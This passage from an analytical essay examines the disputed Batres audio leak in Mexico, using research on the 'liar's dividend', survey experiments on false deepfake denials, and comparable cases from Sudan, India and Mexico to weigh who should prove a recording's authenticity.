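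The Honduran examiners had longer clips than many leaks provide, and at least some of the examiners had files in what the publishers said was the original format, but they still could not agree about a phone call. An examiner who has only a social media copy of the Batres recording should expect to do no better with the same methods.

Voice analysis could show more if an examiner measured its error rates on Batres's voice. The examiner could collect informal recordings that Batres accepts as his own, clone his voice with the software available in October 2023, and record a good mimic imitating him. The examiner would then give all of these recordings the same compression as the earliest surviving copy of the leak, and run the detectors on them and the leak without knowing which file was which. If the leak scored like the clones and unlike the real recordings, the test would give a likelihood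 ratio that applied to this case. Detector makers have also had three years to collect examples from the generators of 2023, so the tools may do better now than they did for the BBC. They would still miss a careful edit of a real conversation, and the examiner would probably need the original file to find one.

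## What a politician gains by calling a recording fake

Without a published verdict on the recording, the effect of Batres's denial depended on how much people trusted his word. In *Deep Fakes*, Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron (2019) coined the term "liar's dividend" for what people gain when they escape responsibility for something they really said or did by calling authentic audio or video a deepfake. The term applies only if the recording is real, the denial is false, and at least some people believe the denial.

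Chesney and Citron's argument has four steps:

1. Some of the most dangerous lies are denials of things that happened, not inventions of things that did not.
2. As fakes improve and warnings about them spread, more people learn that sound and video can be fabricated.
3. People who have learned this also become readier to doubt genuine recordings.
4. Someone caught on a genuine recording can therefore call it a fake and expect more people to believe it than before.

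Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron conclude that the liar's dividend grows as efforts to educate the public about deepfakes succeed. They expect distrust of the news media and people's habit of accepting whatever suits their existing views to add to it.

The third step has some support. *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) cites earlier research in which awareness of misinformation made accurate information seem less credible. This isn't enough to support the fourth step, because listeners who doubt recordings may doubt politicians just as much. Someone who expects every guilty politician to call a recording a deepfake will learn little from the claim.

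*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the dividend as a probability. It is the chance a listener should give to fabrication when a recording is in fact genuine, has passed a detector and carries no signed record of its origin. Suppose listeners think a share p of such recordings are fake. The detector catches a share s of fakes and wrongly flags a share f of genuine recordings, and a share m of genuine recordings are signed in a way forgers cannot copy. Bayes' rule then gives

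dividend = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − m)(1 − f)].

With a weak detector (s = 65%, f = 35%) and no signing, the dividend is about 6% if listeners think one recording in ten is fake, and 35% if they think half are. If 80% of genuine recordings were signed, the 6% would rise to 23%, because a missing signature would look suspicious. Wider signing could make leaks in particular easier to deny, because people who secretly record a politician have good reason not to attach a signature that could identify them.

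### The survey experiments

The main evidence on whether such denials work comes from *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024), which reports five online experiments with 15,287 American adults, run between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant saw a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two from each party, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. Some read about it, and in two of the studies others watched a video. The researchers then showed some participants a made-up response from the politician and asked every participant whether they would support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician.

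Schiff and colleagues tested two kinds of false claim. The first creates "informational uncertainty" by suggesting that so much material is fabricated that nobody can be sure what is true. The second encourages "oppositional rallying", in which the politician blames opponents for a smear and invites supporters to unite against them. Batres's reported denial had elements of both, since he blamed AI and condemned an attempt to put words in his mouth, but he does not name an opponent in the surviving account.

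The table shows the gain in support compared with staying silent. The gain is given in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. Schiff and colleagues use a convention in which 0.1 is a small effect and 0.2 a medium one.

| Scandal shown as | Politician's claim | February 2021 | November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | uncertainty | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Text | rallying | 0.15 | 0.21 |
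| Video | uncertainty | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| Video | rallying | no clear effect | 0.14 |

When a scandal is reported in text, a politician can gain substantial support from a single statement calling it misinformation. In the first study, about 44% of people who read about the scandal and saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read a false claim of misinformation. The rallying claim worked best on people from the politician's own party, but it also won over some from the other party.

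Video was much harder to deny. The share of respondents who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% to 8% between the two studies, which on Chesney and Citron's account should have made the uncertainty claim more effective, yet it still failed against video. The two studies are only loosely comparable because their samples came from different survey companies and the second study took place just after an election.

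It is less clear that mentioning misinformation adds anything to an ordinary denial. In a separate experiment with 2,996 people, the uncertainty claim beat an apology by 0.10 standard deviations, but it beat a simple denial by only 0.06, a difference that could be due to chance. Politicians denied true stories long before deepfakes, and much of the benefit Schiff and colleagues measured may come from denial itself.

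It is also unclear whether the claims worked by changing beliefs. In most of the studies, belief in the scandal did not clearly fall. In the last study, which used a more direct question, 44% of those who saw no response from the politician believed he or she "really said" the words, compared with 35% or 36% of those who read a denial. Some people may support a politician who fights back even if they don't believe the denial.

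### Audio, newer studies and Mexico

None of the five experiments tested audio on its own, and Schiff and colleagues list it as a question for future research. As indirect evidence, *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* (Barari, Lucas and Munger, 2025) found deepfake videos about as credible as false stories told in text or audio. Nieman Lab reported figures of 48% for fake audio, 47% for fake video and 43% for a fake headline. If people find audio as convincing as video, they might resist false denials of audio just as well. But they may also know that a voice is easier to fake than a moving face, which would make a denial of audio more plausible.

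Many people in Mexico probably never heard the Batres clip and only read a paraphrase of it. They were more like the Americans who read about a scandal, the group on whom false denials worked best.

Grohmann and colleagues found a liar's dividend for video as well. In early 2024 they showed 182 people in Germany genuine footage of one of two American politicians slurring their words, along with a claim that the politician was drunk. Participants then read either an apology or a false statement that the video was a deepfake. They rated the two politicians' leadership ability at 4.39 and 4.07 on a seven-point scale after the deepfake claim, and at 2.97 and 3.01 after the apology.

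The gap is large, but it may be due more to the apology than to the lie. A politician who apologises for being drunk at work confirms the accusation, and the experiment had no group in which the politician stayed silent. Participants who read the deepfake claim rated the video as more likely to be manipulated, but that change in belief accounts for only 0.20 of the 1.22-point advantage, about a sixth. The participants were also young and mostly students, and none could vote for either politician.

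The closest parallel to the Batres affair comes from Sudan, where the politician Mubarak Ardol said in July 2023 that a leaked recording of him talking with two other men was AI-generated. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2026) reports that investigations found the recording authentic. The paper also examines 105 of the most-liked comments under Ardol's statement on X, of which 91.4% expressed distrust of the statement and 1.9% accepted it. Many commenters argued that AI could not yet produce the overlapping voices, inside jokes and local slang in the recording.

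Ardol seems to have gained nothing from the people who replied to him, but they are a poor sample of the Sudanese public, since angry people are more likely to comment and other angry people like what they write. The commenters also weren't especially good at spotting fakes. Under a tweet that presented a cloned voice of Sudan's army chief as real, 82.1% of comments were also distrustful, mostly because of who had posted it or what it claimed. Only about a tenth of the reasons given concerned AI.

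The American results carry over to Mexico only in part. Trust in the media is similarly low in both countries. Between 23% and 33% of the Americans who saw no denial said they trusted the media, and Del Pozo and Rojas Arroyo put trust in the news in Mexico at 35% in 2024. The political settings differ more. Schiff and colleagues studied offensive remarks by retired politicians in a two-party system, whereas Batres was in office, the dispute was inside one party, and the alleged offence was trying to influence its choice of candidate. A call to rally against the opposition has no obvious target when both sides belong to Morena. Barari and colleagues found that people often mistake real videos of scandals in their own party for deepfakes, but it is hard to say which way that bias would work in a fight between factions.

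### What Batres stood to gain or lose

If the recording was genuine, denying it protected Batres's public position that the choice of candidate belonged to the party. The denial also shielded him from the charge of using his office against García Harfuch and let him disown the remark that Brugada was far behind. Morena was to announce its choice about ten days after the clip surfaced, so he only needed to give his allies a reason not to act on the recording until then, even if not everyone believed him.

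The main risk of a false denial was exposure. Whoever made the recording might have had a longer version, and anyone else in the conversation could have contradicted Batres. But a person who came forward would have had to admit to secretly recording the head of government or betraying his confidence, so a false denial was safer than it looks. Blaming AI added some risk because it gave experts a specific claim to test, though the tests were poor in late 2023. The American experiment suggests he could have got most of the benefit just by denying that he had said the words.

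If the recording was forged, Batres was telling the truth and the term "liar's dividend" does not apply, but he had no good way to make people believe him. *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,085 people in which fake videos of a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal badly damaged an innocent politician's reputation, whether they were made with AI or ordinary editing. Fact-checks by journalists reduced the damage. An innocent Batres would have needed a similar check from an independent examiner.

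Batres's denial could only be weak evidence of forgery because guilty and innocent politicians mostly say the same thing. Suppose all politicians targeted by a forged recording deny it, and nine in ten of those caught on a genuine one do too. A denial is then only 1.11 times as probable if the recording is forged as if it is genuine. Someone who thought the two equally likely would move from 50% to about 53% confidence in forgery after hearing the denial. Schiff and colleagues similarly suggest that politicians who truthfully rebut a deepfake may find "no truth-teller's dividend either".

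An action that is riskier for a guilty politician than for an innocent one would be better evidence of innocence than a denial. Batres could have promised to publish the result of an independent analysis, whatever it was, or asked prosecutors to trace the first upload. An innocent politician would have had less to fear from either, although he might still have worried that an unreliable detector would give a false result.

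### Who should have to prove what

The people who published the recording should have been the first to provide evidence that it was real. They, or whoever gave it to them, were the most likely to have the original file and to know when and how it was made. Batres could hardly prove that a private conversation never happened, especially if nobody said when it supposedly took place.

Batres said the recording was made with AI, and he should have had to give some grounds for that claim. An elected official has staff, lawyers and hours of recordings of his own voice, so it is reasonable to expect more help from him in examining the recording than from a private citizen.

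Putting the whole burden of proof on either side would make things worse. If a leaker had to prove authenticity beyond doubt before anyone paid attention, politicians could dismiss almost any anonymous recording. Requiring the accused to prove forgery would let anyone with voice-cloning software drive a rival out of a race. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), which concerns trials at the International Criminal Court, points out that a claim of fabrication can be useful even if it never persuades the judges, because it can delay the case and force both sides into expensive disputes between experts.

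A court can order people to hand over files and wait for the results. Morena's leaders and members had no such powers and faced a deadline in early November. The sensible course was to give the clip little weight until someone documented its origin, and to give the claim of AI forgery equally little weight until someone tested it. But suspending judgment protects a politician who really said the words, and it lets a forger benefit from any damage the clip has already done.

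### Two other denials

Mexican politicians could dispute a leaked recording without blaming AI. When Adán Augusto López was interior minister, someone leaked audio of him talking to senators from Morena and its allies. According to El Quintana Roo, he said at the president's morning press conference that the audio had "evidently" been edited and that the edit distorted a private conversation, though he also said that he did not spend his time listening to such things and was going by what others had told him.

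López admitted that the conversation took place and openly repeated his low opinion of INAI, the national transparency institute, calling it inoperative and a source of political spoils. Reporters could still question him about those views, and whoever had the full recording could have refuted his claim of editing by releasing it. Batres's claim of AI forgery went further, because if he was right there was no conversation to discuss. It was also easier to disprove in one respect, since a credible witness who confirmed that the conversation happened would have discredited it. Similar testimony about López's conversation would not have shown whether his words had been edited.

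The Indian politician Palanivel Thiaga Rajan made a claim much closer to Batres's. In April 2023, when he was finance minister of the state of Tamil Nadu, a leader of the rival Bharatiya Janata Party released two clips. In the first, a voice like Thiaga Rajan's seemed to accuse people in his own party of amassing a fortune illegally. He called the clips fabricated and pointed to what AI could now do. Outside experts who later examined both clips for the news site Rest of World judged the second authentic but were less sure about the first, which was short and noisy.

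If the experts were right, Thiaga Rajan's denial of the second clip was false, and any benefit he got from it was a liar's dividend. Their findings don't support the same conclusion about the first clip. Any benefit was limited anyway, because he lost the finance ministry in May, though he stayed in the state cabinet. The experts' findings came out only in July, and a similar examination of the Batres clip would have had to be much faster for Morena to have the results before it chose its candidate.

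### How later reports classify the case

Del Pozo and Rojas Arroyo give the Batres case two conflicting labels. They call it a malicious use of generative AI, which implies the recording was forged, and a liar's dividend, which implies it was genuine. They say they chose their five most prominent cases from 44 found in a media review, but that review covered January to July 2024, and the Batres recording had surfaced months earlier.

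They do not include Batres in their separate list of politicians who falsely blamed AI. The list has two entries, and neither is a strong comparison for his case. One is Paola Angón, a mayor who denied that a recording about paying to be considered for re-election was real. The evidence against her is a 95% authenticity score from detection tools, which means little without the tools' error rates. The other is former president Vicente Fox, who blamed AI for spelling mistakes in his tweets.

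Their list of deepfakes has the opposite problem, because some entries seem to rest on the word of the person recorded. One is an audio in which Azucena Marín Correa, a state comptroller, seems to pressure people to vote for Morena. The only sign of AI they mention is that she blamed AI. Another is a recording of a Morena leader in Veracruz predicting his opponents' victory, which he denied. In the OECD database entry on Mexican audio fakes, a machine wrote the explanation of why they count as AI incidents. If researchers count a recording as a deepfake because the politician denied it, a politician who lies about a genuine recording is also counted as a victim of AI.
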